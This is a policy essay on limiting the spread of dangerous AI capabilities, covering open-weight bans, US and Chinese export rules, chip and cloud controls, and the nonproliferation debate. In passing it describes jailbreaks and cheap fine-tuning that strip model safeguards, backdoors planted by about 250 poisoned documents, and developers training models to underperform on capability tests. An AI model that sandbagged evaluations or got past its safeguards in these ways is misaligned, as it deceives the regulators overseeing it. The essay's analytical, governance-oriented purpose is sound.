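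These results are a good reason for an agency to test a model before using it on important systems, although they do not show that anyone planted the behaviour deliberately. The Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor (a hidden instruction that changes a model's behaviour) in a Chinese model. An agency can enforce a testing requirement through its own purchasing, wherever the developer is, but the requirement does not slow the spread of a dangerous capability.

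### Where export law still reaches

American law has a large exception for published information, which limits the use of export licensing to keep weights from foreign adversaries. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule did not cover weights that had been "published", as the export regulations define the term. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on overseas data centres, formally rescinded it.

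Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang believe that uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face counts as publication under US law. If they are right, a developer could exempt its model from a rule like the 2025 one by releasing the weights publicly. To prevent this, Congress or the Commerce Department would have to require a license to publish weights.

That would raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. When they have tolerated such rules, they have usually wanted narrow criteria, a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. A system with those features would take longer to design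 than an emergency order, but would be more likely to survive a lawsuit. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's closed models would be a poor template for such a system because it was issued without explanation.

Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights. That is roughly true of weights already published, but the government can still influence what happens before and after publication. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, his two main examples are the supply of computing power and services that help users customise models.

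The two chokepoints matter at different times. Controls on computing power can delay the training of future models. Controls on customisation apply after publication, when a foreign customer might pay an American company to adapt a model to a specialised task. A government can regulate that company through its staff, contracts and records, but a downloaded file has none of these. Customers who can adapt the model themselves would hardly be affected, so this control, too, would mainly constrain those with less expertise.

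The National Law Review article warns that a company subject to US export controls can risk violating them through the way it interacts with a Chinese model. Businesses may therefore avoid some uses of Chinese models even without a new law, but this risk is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack.

### What a ban would involve

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The answers depend on which act the law prohibits:

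- *Publishing.* A government can enforce this against developers in its own country, which are few and well known. It can't stop a foreign company from publishing.
- *Hosting and distribution.* Large websites would probably comply. People could still share the files through BitTorrent or a foreign site.
- *Possession.* The police would have to search private computers to find the weights.
- *Commercial use.* Honest companies would mostly obey, particularly those that regulators already inspect. Criminals would have little reason to.

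A ban on publishing is therefore the most practical version, and its effect depends heavily on which country adopts it. Suppose Chinese companies would publish an average of two substitutes a year for some closed model, and American companies an average of one every two years. Adding the rates, as Commey does for parallel routes, gives an expected wait of 1/(2 + 0.5) years, or just under five months, for the first substitute. An American ban would lengthen the wait to six months, and a Chinese ban to two years. The rates are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever one country publishes most of the strong models.

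A joint ban by the United States and China would be far more effective than a ban by either alone, though developers elsewhere might then supply open models instead. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress and would shift global use of open models towards Chinese ones. The shift seems likely, given how popular Chinese models already are.

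Other countries also worry about relying on closed models that a foreign government can switch off. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that the United States would damage its own AI companies if it could cut off access from one day to the next. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise treats the future of open weights as a matter of AI sovereignty. Cheung and Wang make the same point about Chinese users. A government that has the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no provider can withdraw it. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

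Governments in this position would be reluctant to join a general ban. They might accept a narrower rule against publishing models that score too high on a specific test of biological or hacking ability, since it would leave most useful models available.

### The American dispute in 2026

The American debate became heated after some administration officials suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Critics accused Anthropic of supporting a ban. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open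 or closed.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them. But their stated positions are closer than they may appear. Requiring tests for the few most capable models would not be a broad restriction, and developers could still publish if the tests found nothing dangerous. The hard cases are models that fail the tests. Supporters of mandatory testing have to say who could block their release, and opponents of broad restrictions have to say whether any finding would be serious enough to justify a narrow restriction.

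The libertarian Cato Institute disputes that open models are inherently more dangerous. It argues that the greater risk is government restrictions that damage innovation and liberty by favouring one kind of model over another. Open models are often cheaper and more adaptable, and they make it harder for a government to cut people off from information or services. The Cato Institute also cites the attack on Hugging Face as a case where an open model's flexibility helped, although it wrongly attributes the attack to Claude instead of OpenAI's models.

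These benefits are a good reason not to restrict open models as a class, but there is still a narrower case for restricting a particular model with a dangerous ability. The Cato Institute also cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached over 90% of closed models' performance. That makes open models more useful to honest users, but it also makes an irreversible release riskier if dangerous abilities improve along with the others.

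### What Beijing is likely to allow

Cheung and Wang give several reasons why Chinese companies and officials favour open weights. Chinese companies have much less compute than their American rivals, so they benefit when developers around the world improve their models and when Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the published weights. Publishing weights also earns trust. A director at Z.ai said in an interview that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to enter the American market.

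Webster, writing in August, argued that Beijing could certainly stop releases of model weights but evidently had not considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might change it, or a demonstration that a model could help someone create a novel pathogen. Officials may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to block its own releases.

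That last idea is risky because the American models are usually closed when they first appear, so their providers can watch for misuse and cut off users who misuse them. A capability might cause little harm under those conditions and much more once anyone can run it privately. Chinese officials who waited for an American disaster could therefore miss the warning.

A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason for confidence, which was that most people lack the compute to use the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. But attackers can rent compute, and AISI's cost estimates for GLM-5.2 suggest that the price will not stop many criminal groups.

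Some Chinese officials appear concerned about the public release of model weights. CNAS (2026) describes a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as severe as barring public release. Chinese scholars have proposed tiered systems. In one, ordinary models would need only a filing, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and the models most important to national security would in principle remain unpublished.

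On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed something similar. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis from 20 November, explains that the draft would require an export licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three criteria:

1. *At least 10²⁶ training operations.* ChinaTalk found that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
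2. *At least two trillion parameters*, a measure of the model's size. Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. This criterion covers models that need relatively little compute to train for their size, but a company could avoid it by building a slightly smaller one.
3. *A place in the global top ten* for certain capabilities or other measures, such as usage. The draft names no ranking body, so it could cover many models.

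None of these is tied to a fixed level of capability. A model that ranks tenth today may rank fiftieth in two years while remaining just as useful to an attacker. The draft has separate entries for specific hacking abilities, which are better suited to controlling a fixed level of capability. It would prohibit exports of certain technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, and require licences for advanced tools that find software flaws.

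Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, so the rules would not affect existing open-weight models. The Commerce Ministry promises automatic licensing for new releases of restricted technology. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that such exports could proceed upon registration. Automatic licensing applies only to the restricted category, so a general-purpose model that met the thresholds for prohibited hacking technology might be barred from publication. It is unclear how officials would apply those thresholds to a general-purpose model.

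In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville expects the authorities to monitor releases more than obstruct them. An automatic licence for importing goods into China usually takes ten working days, but nobody knows whether technology licences would be as quick. He also warns that the ministries could later use licensing to delay or block a release. That would be a significant change, because officials would have an established procedure for stopping one model without banning open weights altogether.

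The draft would treat cloud services differently from copies of the weights. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an app or a hosted service without a licence. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), though a Chinese provider using its own overseas servers might qualify for automatic licensing. The draft would thus make it easier for China to sell access to its best models while keeping the option of withholding the weights.

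These licensing rules were still a proposal when Akin described them in late November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The draft could also backfire in the short term. ChinaTalk notes that its exemption for public technology gives companies an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the final rules take effect.

The most useful response from other governments would be to discuss the hacking and biology categories with Beijing while it is still deciding how to apply them. An agreement not to publish models that pass any of a few tests in these categories would affect more of the strongest open-weight models than a domestic ban in the United States or Europe would.

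### Safeguards that remain after publication

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that technical safeguards, new standards and societal preparations could make open-weight models safer. Technical safeguards have a major advantage over legal restrictions because they let developers keep publishing model weights. But they are useful only if they still work when the user controls the model.

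Refusals perform badly by that standard, and they can be weak even without retraining. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, which the Manhattan Institute summarises, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Developers can clearly do better than DeepSeek did, and better refusals would stop more casual misuse. But they would not stop someone able to retrain the model, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

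Filtering the training data is more promising than teaching a model to refuse questions about a dangerous procedure. The developer removes documents about the procedure before pre-training, so the model never learns the details. Retraining the model to comply with requests does not restore that knowledge, so an attacker has to find the relevant material, judge whether it is correct, and teach it to the model or supply it with each request.

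Biology suits this method because much of the most dangerous knowledge is specialised. A developer can remove detailed material on making certain viruses more dangerous and still have a model that writes software, translates letters and explains how vaccines work. Novices would benefit less from what remains than experts, who could more easily find and check the missing information.

The filter also has to catch nearly everything. If 50,000 documents contain useful details of a procedure and the filter removes 99% of them, the model will still train on 500. Research by Anthropic and AISI, which the Manhattan Institute cites, found that as few as 250 deliberately poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model. Learning a laboratory procedure is different from learning to react to a hidden trigger, so the number does not carry over directly, but the finding is a reason not to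 assume that a few hundred documents among billions have no effect.

Even if the filter were perfect, a model with a web browser like the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss in its tests could find published papers and explain them to the user. Filtering therefore protects best against knowledge that is hard to find or that people learn by combining many sources, and least against a procedure that one public document explains clearly.

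Legitimate biologists would also lose some of the model's help. A developer could reduce this loss by publishing the filtered version and offering an unfiltered one through vetted access. The developer would have to pay for some additional training, but defenders could get help with sensitive work without the unfiltered weights being published.

Filtering works much less well for hacking. Most of the knowledge needed to exploit some flaws is knowledge that programmers also need to fix them: how a program handles memory, why an input makes it crash and how to change its behaviour. A developer could remove exploit code and hacking tutorials, but removing everything from which a capable model could work out an attack would also remove much of what makes it good at programming.

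If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's filtered answers, a shortage of hacking examples could explain why K3 is weak at hacking, though this is unproven. Filtering might therefore delay advanced attacks, but a government shouldn't rely on it to keep hacking ability out of open-weight models for long.

The developer also has to choose filtering before pre-training begins. If a test just before release finds a dangerous biological ability, removing the documents then means repeating the most expensive stage of training. A regulator that wants filtered models must set the requirement months before it is first needed, and a foreign developer has to agree to follow it. Webster notes that China's rules for generative AI already cover development from training data to the finished service, so Beijing could ask for filtering without giving up open releases. That makes filtering for biology a more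 realistic subject for an agreement with China than a ban on publishing weights.

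## Controlling computing power as training gets cheaper

A government that can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model may still be able to limit the company's access to the chips needed to train it. Such controls will probably continue to influence who can build the most capable models. But each year they do less to keep developers from reaching a given level of capability, and they do very little about a model that is already public and cheap to run.

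### Why chips are easier to control than models

To train a model, a developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but compute requires chips, which are physical objects. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes a 2024 paper in which Sastry, Heim and colleagues call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A government can find a large data centre by its size and electricity use, block a shipment of chips to a particular buyer, and count both the chips and the operations they perform.

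Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a rule that binds these two companies affects most of the world's large AI projects. Ownership is also concentrated. According to Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and China has about 15%.

Some chips get through anyway. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. A frontier training run may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so smuggling on this scale would not by itself support a leading developer. It is more than enough to run existing models, though.

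### Three instruments and their legal status

The simplest instrument is a training threshold, which imposes duties on developers who use more than a set number of operations to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. EU law still presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines also treat training above 10²³ operations as a sign that a model which generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose.

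Chip export controls have changed more often. The United States began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which also covered model weights, would have extended chip licensing worldwide and limited how much computing power each country and company could buy. The Trump administration never enforced it, but most of it formally remained in place until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

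Meanwhile, the US government had relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is now two generations behind the company's best chip, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Under a rule made the following month, the government reviews licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity American customers receive.

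Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. That figure counts approvals rather than completed sales, and Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing restricts imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. These restrictions may have limited Chinese companies' access to the H200 more than American licensing did.

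The third instrument is to make cloud providers check their customers. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips rented them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to a 2023 rule that barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether renting out the chips counted. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now claims that the rule always covered such rentals.

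The rule of 19 November 2026 explicitly addresses renting. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Russia or about 20 other places. That threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

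Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers a customer who rents chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. A data centre therefore has to know something about whom its customers serve. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates and five countries in Southeast Asia and South America.

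The rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS previously told companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed.

| Instrument | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
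| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | Reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US diffusion rule | Chip exports worldwide, and some model weights | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| US rule on H200-class chips | Sales to China, case by case | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
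| US remote-access rule | Data centres that rent out the equivalent of over 750 H100s to restricted companies | In force; existing providers need a licence by mid-February 2027 |

These American checks look for Chinese ownership rather than misuse, so a criminal group with no Chinese owners could rent eight GPUs without triggering them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, consider broader checks, in which cloud providers would verify every customer's identity, scan some workloads for signs of misuse, and monitor for unusual computing patterns. They think the methods would work best together. For example, suspicious text and a sudden jump in computing might together justify inspecting a customer's records, even if neither would alone. But they acknowledge that privacy law, contracts and cost could each make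 this impractical, especially when a customer rents bare hardware and runs its own model.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose training a model to a certain level of performance takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods reduce this by a factor of six every year, which is within the range of published estimates. After two years, the same performance takes 10²⁶/6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The table converts these operation counts into money and time, assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40% of its maximum) and costs $2 an hour to rent.

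| Years from now | Operations needed | Rental cost | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $139 million | Over 10 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million | 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $3.9 million | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $640,000 | 18 days |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | $107,000 | 3 days |

The last column shows that the American limit on rented chips becomes less effective over time in the same way, although it counts chips rather than training operations. A restricted company that stays just under the limit can't realistically train such a model today, but two years from now it could train one in about three months.

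A regulator can respond by leaving the training threshold where it is. The rule still covers the few companies building the largest models, who can afford to comply, and exempts everyone else. But a model can now match the performance that originally justified the rule while using too little computing power to be covered. This has already happened with the threshold in the 2023 American order. If that order were still in force and applied to Chinese companies, it would cover none of their released models, not even Kimi K3.

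If the regulator instead lowers the line each year so that it still covers models with the same performance, it has to supervise far more developers. In two years these would include anyone with $4 million to spend, including many start-ups. In four years the line would be below the 10²³ operations at which the EU starts treating a model as general-purpose, and a university department could cross it. Most of these developers would be harmless, and some would cross the line only because they train inefficiently. The dangerous ones would have little reason to report themselves, so the regulator would need to monitor ordinary data centres closely to find them.

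A government also can't use a single compute threshold both to monitor the frontier and to contain a fixed capability. To monitor the frontier, it should raise the threshold as the leading developers' budgets grow, or it will soon be monitoring their followers as well. Containing a fixed capability requires lowering the threshold as the compute needed to reach that capability falls.

A third choice is to regulate models by what they can do. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) recommends this as a complement to compute rules. Unlike a compute threshold, a rule based on capabilities doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper. But the regulator has to update the tests constantly, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them while keeping its harmful abilities. Compute is still useful because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins,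 when there is no model to test. The sensible approach is to use a compute threshold to decide which models to test and the results to decide which duties apply, though this works only for developers large enough for the regulator to find.

### Dangerous uses of small models

Puri, a researcher at RAND, examines what people can do with models that have fewer than 30 billion parameters, all of which fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The first part of the study uses a public leaderboard's scores for over 5,000 open models. The model size needed to score 35% on a combination of six standard tests fell about tenfold in one year. The best score on the leaderboard was only 52%, so the finding concerns middling models on hard tests. Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

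The second part estimates the computing power that a malicious user would need. Puri took real cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, divided each into tasks such as writing a post or generating a picture, and measured how much computing each task takes on a V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Because details such as image size were uncertain, Puri repeated the calculation with many values. Even the highest estimate for each campaign required no more than ten V100s, which someone could buy on eBay for thousands of dollars.

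Puri then measured the computing power needed for five ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training a recommendation system. Each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. The computing power used in one biomedical experiment could have generated hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would therefore also block all five ordinary uses.

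This is a strong argument against simply lowering the thresholds, but weaker evidence of how much harm small models add. The study calculates what it would take to generate the material, not whether the campaign would succeed, and Puri says that nobody has fully proven that models of this size are good enough. Some of the historical campaigns also took place without modern language models, including the disinformation around Brexit, which involved some 50,000 to 100,000 posts. The added risk is that more people can run such campaigns and that the campaigns are more convincing, and counting chips cannot measure either.

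### Gains that come after training

A training threshold also misses whatever makes a model more capable later. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three main kinds:

- *Inference gains* come from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini when researchers had it repeatedly combine its own candidate answers.
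- *Systems gains* come from the software around the model, such as tools, carefully designed prompts, or several copies working together. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown software flaw.
- *Asset gains* come from things that the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. These mostly help governments.

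Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and users then find tools and prompts that improve it as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The model now performs like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold, but its actual training compute is still below the threshold. The developer may not know how capable the model has become, because users often find the best set-up after release.

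Goemans and colleagues argue that gains from tools increase the number of people who can achieve a dangerous result, even if they don't raise the maximum anyone can achieve. This is a good reply to the objection that a weak model remains weak whatever tools it has, because the number of people is what matters for a fixed capability. They concede that most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Their employer has an interest in rules that give other companies more of the responsibility, but the technical point doesn't depend on that interest.

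Compute controls can affect gains from longer running time much more than gains from better prompts and tools. Running a model for longer requires chips, which the user must own or rent. Prompts and tools are text and code, which anyone can copy once someone has published them.

### What compute controls can still do

Controls on compute still affect who trains at the frontier, because cheaper training has not reduced the leading developers' need for chips. Epoch AI made this argument in early 2025, when many commentators expected DeepSeek's efficient models to reduce demand for chips. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. But its new methods also improve larger models, so leading developers have a reason to train at even greater scale. Over the deep-learning era, spending on AI compute has increased more than a thousandfold while training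 has become steadily more efficient. Spending could level off if AI stopped becoming more useful, as spending on ordinary computers did after 2000, but there is little sign of that yet.

Limiting chips can therefore delay the next frontier model, which may be valuable if governments use the time to prepare. Once a model is public, though, users only have to pay to run it. AISI's simulated network attacks cost $46 each with GLM-5.2, and no plausible restriction on chips will make that unaffordable.

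The same figure shows when it helps to limit how many copies of a model someone can run. A thousand such attempts would cost about $46,000, which a successful criminal group could afford. A limit that begins at 750 chips would not constrain such a group. It matters much more for a state that wants to run millions of copies continuously, to watch its whole population or to automate research. Puri names mass surveillance and swarms of drones as threats that grow with computing power. The threat from a deadly pathogen depends less on computing power, since one successful design might need little of it and still kill a great many people.

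Monitoring compute is also useful for verifying agreements between states. If two governments agree not to train models above a certain size, inspectors can look for the large clusters that such training requires, which is far easier than looking for a file. The agreed limit would have to fall as training became more efficient. Inspectors could not detect individual cyberattacks this way, but they would not need to do so to verify an agreement about the largest models.

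Compute controls can reach some open-weight models because the models are so large. Holding a terabyte of weights in GPU memory takes at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent these, so a cloud provider could check their identity. Renting the GPUs for one harmful use is still cheap, so any protection comes from the identity check rather than the price. Determined users can avoid the check by renting from a careless provider, buying used chips or running the model very slowly on ordinary computers.

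This opportunity probably won't last. If the model size needed for a given ability kept falling tenfold a year, as in Puri's data, a 30-billion-parameter model would match today's two-trillion-parameter models in a little under two years. The size needed for advanced hacking may fall more slowly than the size needed for the test scores Puri measured. Even so, cloud checks against large open-weight models are worth adopting only if a government does so soon.

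### The proposal to put the rules in the chip

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes instead to let open weights circulate and put the safeguards in the hardware. Gomes argues that restricting open weights would make most countries more dependent on foreign providers and push some users towards services that nobody supervises.

The main technique is attestation, in which a secure part of the chip produces a signed statement about what the chip has done. A design called FlexHEG would add a processor that checks the rules, inside a casing that resists tampering. It could confirm that a company trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the model itself. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

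1. Every training run above a set size produces a signed record of the computing used and the chips involved.
2. The most capable models run only as registered copies on approved hardware, so that nobody can secretly duplicate them.
3. Each chip regularly proves that it is following the rules. If it fails to check in, it loses some functions but doesn't shut down.

The first rule doesn't solve the problem Gomes uses to justify the proposal. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine a model's safeguards, and rightly concludes that the most dangerous modifications can fall below any threshold. A record of large training runs would not include them either. The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can run it on a chip without such restrictions.

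Chips already sold will keep working for years, and engineers could add only some of the functions to them. Gomes compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer by regulating new production while older equipment remained in use. As chips with these functions enter the market, the share of computing power without them will shrink.

The comparison with old refrigerators works for frontier training but not for training a model to a fixed level of capability. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all new chips follow the rules from 2028. By 2031, chips made before then would make up only an eighth of the total, too little for most frontier projects. But if training also became six times more efficient each year, those chips could do work in 2031 that would have taken 216 times as many in 2028. Old refrigerators do not become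 more dangerous in this way. Old chips eventually fail, but the V100s in Puri's study were about nine years old and still for sale.

The technology also needs more work. Most secure computing today runs on ordinary processors, and Gomes cites tests in which GPUs ran language models about 12 times faster on average. Protecting the largest models will require GPUs with the same security, and cooperation from Nvidia and TSMC. Buyers may also hesitate, because whoever can restrict a chip remotely could do so to harm political opponents or commercial rivals. Gomes would require several parties to approve any restriction, along with public logs, independent audits and rules that expire unless renewed. These conditions are sensible, but a country that distrusts Washington may still prefer a chip without the module.

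Chips that could prove their location and record large training runs would be more realistic as a first step for enforcing export controls than for preventing the misuse of open-weight models. Under the November rule, American exporters have to rely largely on what overseas data centres tell them about their customers, and such chips would make some of those claims easier to check. Gomes suggests offering manufacturers easier exports in return for adding these features, which would give Nvidia a commercial reason to develop them.

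## Preparing society for capabilities that will spread

Controls on access, model weights and chips can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they are unlikely to prevent it for good. Governments therefore have to decide how to divide their effort between lengthening the delay and preparing for its end. For most threats, the best policy is a short delay combined with urgent work on defences. The hard cases are threats that would take much longer to build good defences against than any delay could last.

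### The case for nonproliferation

The fullest argument for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It has five steps:

1. *AI will give small groups abilities that only states used to have.* In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. A similar group with expert guidance could do far worse.
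2. *Attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure.* Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen. Power and water systems may go without software fixes for years or decades, because they have to run without interruption or because the software's maker has gone out of business.
3. *The harm could be catastrophic.* Pathogens copy themselves, so a small release can become a global disaster.
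4. *Terrorists are less predictable than states.* Governments can't rely on deterring them and must limit what they are able to do.
5. *Similar restrictions have worked before.* Export controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials have helped to make attacks with such weapons rare.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments should restrict access to AI that can help build weapons of mass destruction. They would let a technology spread freely if it helped defenders more than attackers. They consider the right policy debatable if attackers gain more but the damage stays local.

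One proposal combines three kinds of control. Compute security means tracking advanced chips and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting weights from terrorists and from insiders who might leak them. AI security includes refusals, filters and identity checks. Its proponents don't expect companies to keep weights safe from a superpower, since the necessary measures would drive away many of the foreign researchers those companies depend on. They also want governments to agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

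### Toner's reply

Toner accepts that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society is not ready. She disagrees that indefinite nonproliferation is the answer:

1. Terrorists need only a fixed level of capability, which quickly becomes cheaper to reach.
2. Keeping it scarce therefore requires surveillance that becomes more intrusive every year and also misses more.
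3. Restrictions can buy time, but only defences can protect people after that.

The rapid fall in training costs supports her. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that compute largely determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark performance. The correlation is a good reason to expect the best models to need many chips, but it doesn't show that a given ability will need as many next year as it does now.

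The two sides are closer than this suggests. Toner supports short delays and doesn't oppose any of the three kinds of control as part of a broader strategy. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start. They often worry at least as much about losing control of AI systems as about terrorists, but emphasize terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Toner thinks this makes them less credible, because listeners hear a proposal for permanent surveillance.

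### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Horowitz and Kahn attack the precedent itself. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe three differences between AI and nuclear weapons:

- *AI has far more uses.* Less than 10% of the world's energy comes from nuclear power, so restricting nuclear technology inconveniences relatively few people. AI is useful in almost every industry.
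- *AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium.* Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.
- *The military value of AI is a matter of degree.* Even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly better model is only slightly more useful.

The first two differences are serious problems for a long-term ban. The third concerns rivalry between states and matters less for terrorism. Someone trying to make a particular pathogen may fail with one model and succeed with a slightly better one.

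Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and that the main question is how to use it. They prefer to rely on standards and on existing bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Those bodies can make legitimate products safer, but they have little power over a criminal who has downloaded a model.

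Biology is also harder to police than nuclear technology. In a reply to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution notes that biological work in laboratories and on computers lacks the large, distinctive facilities that inspectors look for. Countries have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

### What restriction costs

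Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warn against "extraordinary" government intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The US directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's models had all three features. It responded to feared misuse, cut off honest customers, and came as a letter from a government department.

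Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every such measure, but they want a stronger justification for each additional feature. They also ask advocates where they would stop. For example, if a government restricts closed models and attackers switch to open-weight ones, will it restrict those next, and then the movement of researchers?

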